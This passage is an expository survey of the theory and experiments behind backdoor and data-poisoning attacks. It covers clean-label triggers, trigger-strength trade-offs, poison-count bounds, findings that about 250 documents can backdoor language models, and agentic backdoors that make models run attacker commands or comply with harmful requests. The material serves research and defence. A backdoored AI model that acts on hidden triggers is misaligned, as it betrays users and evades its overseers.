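An attacker does not always need wrong labels, even when they can alter very few pictures. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that makes neighbouring pixels alternately brighter and darker by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels. They added it to 20 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, 0.04% of the training set, without any other distortion. The trigger then succeeded on 95.7% of test pictures from other classes, compared with 5.2% for a network trained on clean data. Turner and colleagues' attack reached 0.6% with the same number of pictures and the same limit on the change.

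Yang and colleagues chose the pattern by asking which small change stands out most from the natural variation between pictures. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which describes how pixel values vary together, they look for the trigger $v$ that maximises

$$v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$$

under the limit on each pixel. This quantity is large when $v$ points in a direction in which natural images vary little. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so a pattern that alternates at every pixel is very unusual. Yang and colleagues prove that it is the best choice under a simple model of this smoothness. The proof concerns how much the pattern stands out, and only the experiments show that networks learn it.

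The linear arithmetic does not predict this result, because twenty correctly labeled pictures among 50,000 should give the trigger far less weight than the signal. Even a single triggered picture gave a success rate of 74.4%. With one picture, nothing in the labels distinguishes the trigger from everything else peculiar to that picture, so the trigger must have been much easier for the network to use. Deep networks evidently learn some patterns far more readily than others of the same size, and a distinctive enough trigger can compensate for the lack of wrong labels.

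The advantage depends on the data and the network. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues reached 83.8% with a stronger trigger and 520 pictures, 40% of the target class. On CIFAR-10 with 20 pictures, two transformer networks reached only 50.2% and 35.8%.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, prove when a clean-label attack must succeed. The difficulty is that the training set contains no triggered pictures from other classes, so a network can fit all of it and still ignore the trigger on those pictures. Their theorem sets three conditions:

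- When the trigger is added to pictures of the target class, a network trained on clean data gives that class a low probability.
- The trigger looks much the same on pictures of every class.
- The network trained on the poisoned data and the one trained on clean data give the attacker's class different probabilities, and the gap between them is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for a picture with the trigger added.

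If all three conditions hold, a network with a low enough loss on a large poisoned training set will give the attacker's label to most triggered pictures from other classes. The first condition has the same effect as a wrong label, because the trigger cancels the normal evidence for the class. The conditions are sufficient for the attack to succeed, but the theorem does not prove that they are necessary.

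### How trigger strength changes what the classifier learns

So far the trigger in the linear model has had a fixed length. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) vary the length in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. In their model, the inputs of the two classes form clouds around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same spread. The attacker picks inputs from class $-1$ that make up a share $\varphi$ of the training set, adds $\alpha v$ to each, where $v$ has length one and $\alpha$ is the length of the trigger, and changes their labels to $+1$. A linear classifier then trains on the result, with a penalty on large weights. The theory applies when the number of input variables is comparable to the number of examples.

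Two numbers describe what the classifier learns. The *signal alignment* $h_\mu$ is the average value of $w \cdot \mu$, and the *trigger alignment* $h_v$ is the average value of $w \cdot v$. A normal test input has an average score of $h_\mu$ in favour of its true class. A test input of class $-1$ with a trigger of strength $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ has an average score of

$$\alpha_{\text{test}}\, h_v - h_\mu$$

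in favour of the attacker's class.

The formulas are simplest for the squared loss, $\tfrac12(1-\tilde{y}f)^2$, under which each example pushes in proportion to how far its score falls short of 1. Clean examples fall short by $1 - h_\mu$ on average, and poisoned ones by $1 + h_\mu - \alpha h_v$. If the trigger has nothing to do with the signal, Flynn and colleagues' solution amounts to two balance equations:

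$$h_\mu = \tau g_{\mu\mu}\big[(1-\varphi)(1-h_\mu) - \varphi(1+h_\mu-\alpha h_v)\big], \qquad h_v = \tau g_{vv}\,\varphi\,\alpha\,(1+h_\mu-\alpha h_v).$$

The factors $\tau g_{\mu\mu}$ and $\tau g_{vv}$ measure how easily the classifier can use each direction, given the spread of the data and the penalty on weights. With both factors set to 1 and 5% poison, the solution is

$$h_\mu = \frac{0.9 + 0.0475\,\alpha^2}{2 + 0.0975\,\alpha^2}, \qquad h_v = \frac{0.145\,\alpha}{2 + 0.0975\,\alpha^2}.$$

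The last two columns of the table give the average score in favour of the attacker's class for a triggered test input. A positive number means the attack usually works.

| Training trigger $\alpha$ | Signal alignment | Trigger alignment | Score with test trigger fixed at 4.5 | Score with test trigger equal to $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.069 | −0.14 | −0.38 |
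| 2 | 0.456 | 0.121 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| 4.5 | 0.468 | 0.164 | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| 10 | 0.481 | 0.123 | +0.07 | +0.75 |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.071 | −0.17 | +0.93 |

At $\alpha = 0$ there is no trigger, and the poison consists only of wrong labels, which reduce the signal alignment to 0.45, from 0.50 with no poison. A stronger trigger accounts for more of each wrong label, so the wrong labels reduce the signal alignment less. The alignment rises towards 0.487, the value the classifier would reach if it were trained only on the 95% of examples that are clean.

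As $\alpha$ grows, the trigger alignment rises, peaks near $\alpha = 4.5$, and then falls. It falls because the trigger in the training examples becomes so large that a small weight on it is enough to fit their labels. At $\alpha = 20$, a weight of 0.071 adds 1.41 to the score of each poisoned training example. The same weight adds only 0.32 for a test trigger of strength 4.5, which is too little to overcome the signal. Making the training trigger too strong therefore weakens the attack if the attacker cannot make the test trigger equally strong. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a stop sign, whose size is limited. They prove that the trigger alignment also peaks and then falls towards zero under the logistic loss.

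The attack does not weaken if the test trigger gets stronger along with the training trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses equal trigger strengths in training and testing, in a similar model with one added unit that squares its input. Training on clean data gives this unit no weight, but poisoned examples turn it into a trigger detector. The success rate in that model levels off as the trigger gets stronger, consistent with the last column of the table.

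Flynn and colleagues also find that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. A classifier trained on limited data picks up random weights unrelated to the signal or the trigger, and a stronger signal outweighs them more often. Without these random weights, a higher signal alignment would only make the classifier more confident. For a linear classifier that separates aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, they calculate that the random weights cause about a fifth of the variance in its scores.

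They checked the results on a deep network, ResNet-18, with the same two classes. They added a 2×2-pixel patch to the corner of some aeroplane pictures, which made up 5% of the training set, and labelled them as cars. They varied the strength of the training trigger over 20 values, kept the test trigger fixed, and trained 25 networks at each strength. Clean accuracy rose with the training strength, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell. In a separate test of different trigger directions, the attack worked best in the directions along which the pictures vary least, as the theory predicts and as Yang and colleagues' checkerboard pattern illustrates. The check covers only one architecture, two classes and one poisoning rate, and the proofs apply only to linear classifiers.

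Results from the clean-label attacks fit this account. Yang and colleagues trained one set of networks on 20 pictures with a trigger of 4 brightness levels and another on 20 pictures with a trigger of 10. When both sets were tested with a trigger of 10, the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time on the first and 95.7% on the second, so training with the stronger trigger did not help. Turner and colleagues also trained with a faint trigger. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time at test, a fully visible version succeeded almost every time.

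### Is a backdoor just a strong feature?

In the linear model, $v$ affects the gradient in the same way as any other direction that predicts the labels. Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that a trigger is simply a feature of the training data, and that nobody can tell it from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

They define a feature as any property that an input either has or lacks, so "contains a yellow square" is a feature just as "has cat ears" is. They also point out that nobody has a precise mathematical description of natural images, which would be needed to define a trigger as a deviation from them. Two examples support the argument. In the first, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained network then tended to classify any picture as a cat when they added a hat to it. In the second, they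 left the training set unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture was often enough to make an ordinary ImageNet network classify it as "tennis ball". *EX-RAY* (2021) describes a similar natural trigger that shows the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird.

If Khaddaj and colleagues are right, every method for detecting backdoors depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, for example, and a hat is not. Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the training set. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average output for the given label on examples with a certain feature when $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set. The strength of the feature at $k$ is

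$$g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such example. For a successful backdoor, $g$ is low without poison and high with it, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

To test the assumption, they trained 100,000 small networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, mostly on random halves of the data, and estimated how each training example affected the output for every other. In seven versions, a measure of strength ranked a random poisoned example above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, where 5% of the examples had the trigger and a wrong label, the figure was only 61%. Half of that training set still contained enough triggered examples for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding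 one more made no difference. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, the figure rose to 99%. A backdoor can therefore work perfectly but have almost no measured strength if the subsets used to measure it contain too many triggered examples.

That measure used knowledge of which examples were poisoned. A detection method without this knowledge ranked the examples correctly 74–96% of the time. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained, the networks classified 83–85% of triggered pictures correctly in all eight cases, while their accuracy on normal pictures fell by two or three percentage points.

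One objection is that Khaddaj and colleagues use examples to argue that backdoor triggers are indistinguishable from natural features, but do not prove it. Their theorem is about detecting backdoors when the strongest-feature assumption holds. The hats and the tennis ball show that *some* triggers look natural, so no method can catch every backdoor without ever flagging a natural feature. But these examples don't show that a yellow square on a stop sign is hard to tell from the features of a speed-limit sign.

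Another objection is that a tennis ball is evidence for the class "tennis ball", whereas a sticker is not evidence for a speed limit, and anyone who looks at the relabelled stop signs can see that their labels are wrong. The claim still holds, because it covers only methods without such outside knowledge, but it matters less in practice for relabelling attacks. It matters more for the hats, where every label is correct and an inspector would have to judge whether the network should connect hats with cats at all. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer programs, treats a feature as a natural backdoor when the model relies on it far more than the rest of the evidence justifies, but notes that the boundary is not always clear.

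The word "strongest" is also open to dispute. *BAN* (2024) examined how prominent triggers are among the features that a trained network computes just before its final layer. Simple patches like those in Gu and colleagues' attack were less prominent than more advanced triggers and harder to separate from ordinary features, although the patch attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. A highly effective trigger therefore need not stand out inside the network, though prominence in this sense differs from Khaddaj and colleagues' definition of strength, which concerns the effect of adding training examples.

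Evidence from inside language models partly supports the comparison with features. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models in which a trigger phrase switches the output to another language. They listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. In models of different sizes, the two lists shared three to six heads, so the trigger used parts that the model already had for ordinary text. In models from the same family, *LLM Forensics* (2026) located internal features that respond to such triggers and found that removing selected ones suppressed the switch. Both studies started from known triggers. It is harder to tell which of a model's many features somebody planted when the trigger is unknown.

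## How much poison a backdoor needs

Some kinds of classifier cannot follow both the ordinary rule and the attacker's, however many poisoned examples the attacker adds. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) work out which kinds can follow both in two-class problems.

In this setting, the attacker takes random inputs from one class, adds a trigger that leaves their true class unchanged, and relabels them. The learner has a fixed collection $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, which includes the true rule $h^*$, and picks any one that makes the fewest errors on the clean and poisoned examples together.

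### Room for a second rule

The *memorisation capacity* of $\mathcal{H}$ is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, that its classifiers can label arbitrarily while staying correct on the task. For every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k = \pm 1$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ must satisfy

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1,$$

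where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of normal inputs. Despite the name, the definition concerns whole sets of inputs and not single mislabelled examples.

For a backdoor, each set contains the examples of one class with one of the attacker's possible triggers added. Manoj and Blum prove that if the capacity for these sets is at least one, some trigger gives a successful attack. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ fit every clean and poisoned label. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ backdoors at the same time.

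If a linear classifier's inputs have $d$ dimensions but normal inputs vary in only $s$ of them, its capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if 100 of the 784 pixels in a set of digit images are always black, the weights on those pixels never affect a normal image, so an attacker can use them for a trigger. With enough unused dimensions, a random direction is very likely to work, so the attacker doesn't need to know which ones are unused.

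Linear classifiers have no capacity when normal inputs fill a convex region, such as a solid ball, and can occur anywhere in it, because any shift of the boundary would misclassify some of them. More flexible classifiers can have capacity even then. For example, inputs might be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true rule that changes class once along the way. If the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ may change class up to 11 times, they have ten spare changes. Isolating one more point takes two, so the capacity is at least 5.

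### A number that ignores the clean data

The number of poisoned examples that suffices in this setting does not depend on the size of the clean training set. A short argument shows why when $\mathcal{H}$ contains a finite number $N$ of classifiers. Take a classifier that gives the attacker's label to less than a share $1-\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs. The chance that it fits $m$ random poisoned examples is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The chance that *any* such classifier fits them all is therefore at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ once

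$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}.$$

If the learner chooses among a million classifiers ($N = 10^6$), about 170 poisoned examples are enough to give the backdoor a 90% success rate with 95% probability. This number doesn't depend on the size of the clean set, because the learner picks a classifier that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. For infinite collections of classifiers, Manoj and Blum replace $\ln N$ with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a collection can produce.

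This bound is often far higher than the number of poisoned pictures an attack needs. The VC dimension of linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 is about 3,000, the number of pixel values in each picture, so the bound is tens of thousands of poisoned pictures, whereas Turner and colleagues needed 75. The guarantee is even less useful for a large neural network, because the network could memorise each poisoned picture separately and ignore the trigger.

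The theorems also don't account for how the learner finds its classifier. They treat classifiers that fit the training set equally well as interchangeable, but gradient descent reaches some much sooner than others. The number of poisoned examples the theorems call for doesn't depend on the strength of the trigger either.

A trigger's strength matters once training limits the size of the weights. Suppose a linear classifier must score every training example at least 1 in favour of its label. A normal input of class $-1$ then scores at most $-1$, and the same input with trigger $v$ must score at least $+1$, so $w \cdot v \ge 2$ and the weight vector must have length at least $2/\|v\|$. A fainter trigger therefore needs larger weights, which a penalty on large weights discourages. Manoj and Blum use this argument to show that a learner with a suitable limit on the weights cannot fit a sufficiently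 poisoned training set.

### A neuron that can learn the trigger

Seddik and Seddik calculate how trigger strength and poison share trade off in the model mentioned earlier, a linear classifier with one added unit that squares its input:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The vector $u$ is the direction that the unit responds to, and $\beta$ is the weight on its response. The training data form three clusters. Clean inputs of class $+1$ lie around $\mu$, clean inputs of class $-1$ lie around $-\mu$, and poisoned inputs lie around $\mu + \alpha v$ with the label $-1$. The poison makes up a share $\pi$ of the inputs from class $+1$, so with two equal classes, $\pi = 1\%$ means that 0.5% of the training set is poisoned.

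The arithmetic is simplest when the trigger is perpendicular to the signal and the inputs in each cluster have a spread of one in every direction. Let $S$ be the length of $\mu$. Training minimises the squared loss, and on clean data it gives $\beta = 0$ and an average score of $S^2/(1+S^2)$ for class $+1$. The poisoned inputs start with that same score but have the label $-1$, so the clean classifier misses their labels by

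$$r = 1 + \frac{S^2}{1+S^2} = \frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

For small $\pi$, training corrects part of this error in two ways:

$$w \cdot v \approx -\frac{\pi}{2}\,\alpha\, r, \qquad \beta \approx -\frac{\pi}{2}\,\alpha^2\, r \quad (\text{if } u = v).$$

The linear weight grows with the trigger's strength and the squared unit's weight grows with the square of the strength. A triggered test input multiplies the first by $\alpha$ and half the second by $\alpha^2$. Apart from a small constant, its score changes by

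$$-\frac{\pi r}{2}\left(\alpha^2 + \frac{\alpha^4}{2}\right).$$

At $\alpha = 5$, the squared unit contributes 12.5 times as much as the linear part.

These approximations stop working once the classifier has corrected most of the error. As the poison gets rarer and the trigger stronger, the exact success rates approach

$$\Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^2}{\pi\alpha^2+2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\pi\alpha^4}{\pi\alpha^4+4}\right),$$

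where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The first formula is for a classifier without the squared unit, and the second is for one whose unit has learned the trigger. An attacker who wants a given success rate has to keep $\pi\alpha^2$ constant in the first case and $\pi\alpha^4$ constant in the second. The required strength is therefore proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ or to $\pi^{-1/4}$. With 100 times less poison, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger without the learned feature, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger with it.

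The table gives the strength that these formulas require for a 90% success rate when $S = 1.5$, which corresponds to a clean accuracy of 93%. The unit is the spread of normal inputs in the trigger's direction.

| Poison share of class $+1$ | Strength without the squared unit | Strength with a learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

Both formulas have the same upper limit, about 98.5% for $S = 1.5$. The learned feature reduces the amount of poison a backdoor needs but doesn't improve the best possible attack.

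### Why the poison turns the feature towards the trigger

The classifier without the squared unit represents a network in the lazy regime. A frozen random feature barely helps an attacker, because in 1,000 dimensions a random direction $u$ typically has an overlap $h = u \cdot v$ of about 0.03 with the trigger $v$, and $\beta$ shrinks with $h^2$.

If training can move $u$, the poisoned data cause gradient descent to turn it towards the trigger. When $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the squared response has the same distribution in all three clusters, so it cannot help to fit any label. When $u$ overlaps with $v$, the squared response is larger on poisoned inputs than on clean ones, and a negative $\beta$ brings the poisoned inputs' scores closer to the label $-1$. To leading order, this lowers the loss by $(\pi\alpha^2 h^2 r/4)^2$, which grows with the fourth power of the overlap. With clean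 data alone, turning $u$ in any direction does not lower the loss in this way.

The theorem assumes that $u$ exactly equals the trigger direction (adjusted for the shape of the clusters when their spread is uneven). Seddik and Seddik also trained $u$ along with everything else, at a poison share of 10%. The overlap fell from 0.95 for a trigger of strength 4 to 0.64 at strength 16, but the success rate stayed within three percentage points of the best any direction could give. A partly aligned feature is enough to get the rate that needs less poison when $h$ is above roughly $\pi^{1/4}$, or about 0.3 for 1% poison.

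### Why clean accuracy hardly moves

The poison makes the classifier slightly more likely to output $-1$, so it misclassifies more clean inputs of class $+1$ near the boundary and fewer of class $-1$. Because the two classes are symmetric, these effects cancel to first order in $\pi$, and average accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. With $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 1\%$, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on class $+1$ and rises by the same amount on class $-1$. As with Gu and colleagues' traffic signs, an owner who checked each class separately could in principle notice the change.

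Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a more general version for any smooth model trained to a well-defined minimum. A poison share $\varepsilon$ moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that movement, $\varepsilon^2$. In their own language models, however, the damage to clean performance grew as a non-integer power of the poison share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. The square law may therefore not carry over to large models. The result does not show that backdoors leave visible traces, because the experiments used larger poison shares than a backdoor attacker would and measured only general language quality.

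### Tests with images

Seddik and Seddik tested the two exponents on artificial data modeled on handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and CIFAR-10 ships and birds. They measured each dataset's class averages and how its pixels vary together, then drew 10,000 examples from Gaussian clusters with the same statistics. For poison shares between 1% and 36%, they searched for the trigger strength that gave a success rate of 60% or 90%. The slopes were near $-1/2$ without the squared unit and $-1/4$ with it. This confirms the algebra for finite samples, but a test on Gaussian data can't show whether real pictures break the theory's Gaussian assumption.

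With a trigger of strength 1 and 1% poison, the attack on the handwritten digits succeeded 97% of the time with the squared unit and 15% without it. The trigger detector may not explain the whole gap, because clean accuracy also differed. It was 97% with the unit and 85% without, whereas the theory gives both classifiers nearly the same accuracy.

A separate experiment compared ordinary neural networks whose features stayed nearly fixed during training with ones whose features could change freely. At every poison share, a weaker trigger was enough for the networks whose features could change. This supports the idea that the effect has the same direction outside the one-unit model, but the exact exponents depend on assuming a single squared unit, the squared loss and unlimited data.

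### 250 documents

Language models are a harder test because their training sets are very large and grow with the model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

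The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text, and with 250 documents the final rise exceeded 200.

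The pattern held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of their share of the data. Each example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, perhaps because fewer training steps then included poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

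The same held in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a finished language model into an assistant. The trigger made a model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### A share in one theory, a count in the other

For a fixed model, Souly and colleagues' result agrees with Manoj and Blum's theorem, in which the number of poisoned examples sufficient for a backdoor does not depend on the number of clean examples. But in the theorem, the sufficient number of poisoned examples rises with the flexibility of the model, while Souly and colleagues saw no such rise across a twentyfold range of model sizes. The theorem also assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly, which language models do not do.

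Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the constant count, but at a fixed trigger strength their formulas require a minimum *share* of poison, so doubling the training set would double the number of poisoned examples needed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest to the largest standard model. To compensate, the trigger would have had to become about 2.2 times stronger under the $-1/4$ law or 4.7 times stronger under the $-1/2$ law, but they used the same trigger throughout. Larger models might respond more strongly to it, but nobody has measured this. The experiments therefore do not test the exponents, the squared trigger detector or the claim that feature learning is what reduces the amount of poison needed.

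The two theories differ here because they make different assumptions about clean data in the trigger's direction, $v$. In Seddik and Seddik's model, every clean input varies randomly along $v$, so any weight on $v$ adds errors on clean inputs. More clean data make those errors matter more in training, so the attack needs more poison. In Manoj and Blum's linear example, clean inputs have no component along $v$, so adding clean data does not counteract the trigger. Seddik and Seddik's formulas approach the same result as the variation along $v$ shrinks, because they express the required strength in units of that variation. A phrase that never appears in ordinary text is probably close to this case. That would explain, without invoking feature learning, why a constant number of poisoned examples is enough, though the slow decay under clean training suggests that clean text counteracts the trigger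 somewhat.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

Later experiments support a threshold in the number of poisoned examples, but the threshold differs widely between them. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters learned to answer a trigger with the word "Sure". The response rate climbed to nearly 100% between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, with a similar trend for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make a model with 4 billion parameters secretly use another program (a hidden tool call). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000, but near the threshold it depended on the random seed.

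Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much harder target. They poisoned only the initial training of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

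With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, the largest model reached 1.4% for one trigger, a rare string of characters. With a poison share of 0.1%, about half a million documents, the same model reached 10.5% for the rare string and 92.7% for a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths. The success rate can therefore differ about ninefold between two triggers with the same amount of poison.

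This does not refute Souly and colleagues, who had left open whether their finding extends to complex behaviours and whether backdoors survive later training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise cautions that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents does not show that so few could plant a complex policy for stealing data. The two studies' documents also differed in length. Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200 tokens and Souly and colleagues' about 1,680, so 2,500 of the shorter documents contain only slightly more text than 250 of the longer ones.

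One pair of results fits poorly with a constant count of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-string trigger, success was 20.8% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.8% for the 4-billion model, which trained on 2.5 times as much text. However, each figure comes from a single run, and at the 0.1% poison share, three runs of the larger model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. When all three models trained on the same text with the same poison, larger models were more vulnerable. Average success with the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%.

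### When clean data strengthen the backdoor

If a backdoor needs a constant number of poisoned examples, adding clean data doesn't weaken the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data strengthens it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on test images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified only 9.8% of them as "7". Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 to the training set raised the rate to 60.5%.

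In the first training set, the shapes of the digits 0 to 4 predicted the label "7" as well as the patch did. To see how training divides the score between two such features, suppose a linear model is trained on poisoned examples that each contain a shape feature of length 3 and a trigger of length 1. The smallest weight vector that fits the label gets 90% of the score from the shape and 10% from the trigger, in proportion to their squared lengths. Adding clean examples with the same shape and a different label cancels the weight on the shape, so the whole score has to come from the trigger.

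Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in language models. They instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, and marked these poisoned lists with the user name Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists, the fine-tuned model answered users called Michael in German 72% of the time. The backdoor still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however many clean ones they added. An inspector who trains a model only on a suspicious batch may therefore see no backdoor, even if the batch has enough poisoned examples to plant one when it is part of the full dataset.

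## How a poisoned training run departs from a clean one

Poisoned examples change the gradient and therefore the *training trajectory*, the sequence of parameter values a network passes through during training. An investigator who suspects poisoning could compare the suspect run with a clean run, which uses the intended data without planted examples or labels. The two runs can differ in their parameters, the direction of their gradients, or the behavior of the finished networks. A large difference in one does not imply a large difference in the others.

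### Three measures and their baseline

The *parameter distance* between networks $A$ and $B$ is $\|\theta_A - \theta_B\|$, the length of the difference between their lists of parameters. It means little unless both runs start from the same parameters. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the network's outputs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a layer with $b$ neurons has $b!$ such orderings, so two networks can be far apart and behave identically. A small distance doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a small change to the parameters can be enough to insert one.

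The *gradient angle* compares the directions of two gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ through their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|}.$$

The cosine similarity depends on which gradients the investigator compares. In the one-feature model with 1,000 examples, the first push along the signal is 500 with correct labels and 450 with 50 flipped labels. Both point along $\mu$, so the cosine similarity between the two runs is 1. Within the run with flipped labels, the correctly labelled and mislabelled examples push in opposite directions, so the cosine similarity between the two groups is $-1$.

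The *behavioural difference* is the share of inputs in a chosen set $S$ on which the two networks disagree:

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\,[f_A(x) \neq f_B(x)].$$

Between a backdoored network and a clean one, this share is small for ordinary test pictures and large for triggered ones.

Two clean runs also differ from each other on all three measures if they use different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The investigator therefore needs several clean runs as a baseline. If the suspect run were clean too, it would be as likely as any of the $k$ baseline runs to give the most extreme value on a given measure, so it would do so with probability $1/(k+1)$. With nineteen baseline runs this probability is 5%, but few owners can afford to train a large model nineteen more times.

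### How poisoned gradients differ from clean ones

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, looked for a sign common to all poisoning attacks. They worked mainly with FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and compared poisoned and clean examples within the same training run. For each epoch, they averaged the gradients of each group, then calculated the ratio of the two averages' lengths and the cosine similarity between them.

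Researchers blended pictures of coats over 100 pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added the results to 10,800 clean pictures. With the strongest blend, each poisoned picture was in effect a mislabelled coat. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the poisoned and clean pictures was below zero, so training on the poisoned pictures worked against training on the clean ones. The poisoned pictures also had longer gradients, especially when the researchers added them after the network had learned the clean data. The one-feature model predicts this, because at margin $m$ a wrong label produces a gradient $e^m$ times as long as a correct one does. The ratio is 1 before training and 7.4 at a margin of 2.

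Hong and colleagues added a trigger, a white square, to 1% of the pictures, labelled them all "coat", and continued training a network that already knew the clean data. The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones at first, but the difference shrank over the 20 epochs, and the cosine similarity between the two moved towards zero. The network had learned to respond to the square without much conflict with its existing features.

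Gradient size is a poor guide to an attack's harm. When Hong and colleagues added 40 examples with randomly flipped labels for every 100 clean ones, the poisoned examples' gradients were on average 2.5 times as long as the clean ones'. A more sophisticated attack with the same number of poisoned examples had almost the same ratio but reduced accuracy by 18% in relative terms, compared with 3% for the random flips. The highest ratio, about 7.5, came from a single altered shopping record with a correct label, which made a classifier misclassify one chosen customer record.

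The researchers capped the length of every example's gradient to test whether the long gradients made the attacks work. A strict cap reduced the success rate of single-record attacks on a linear classifier from 47% to 9%. An attacker who could add several records still succeeded more than 94% of the time, but needed about five records on average instead of one.

*BackdoorBench* later measured gradients in an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, using a relabelling attack that blends a faint image into each poisoned picture. The poisoned gradients were again longer than the clean ones, especially early in training. They were also more consistent across examples. When the researchers divided the squared average of each parameter's gradient by its variance across examples, the result was much larger for the poisoned pictures. They attribute this to the shared label, since poisoned pictures all push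 the network towards one class, while clean pictures push it towards ten. Bathula and Joshi found that random wrong labels instead spread the gradients over many directions.

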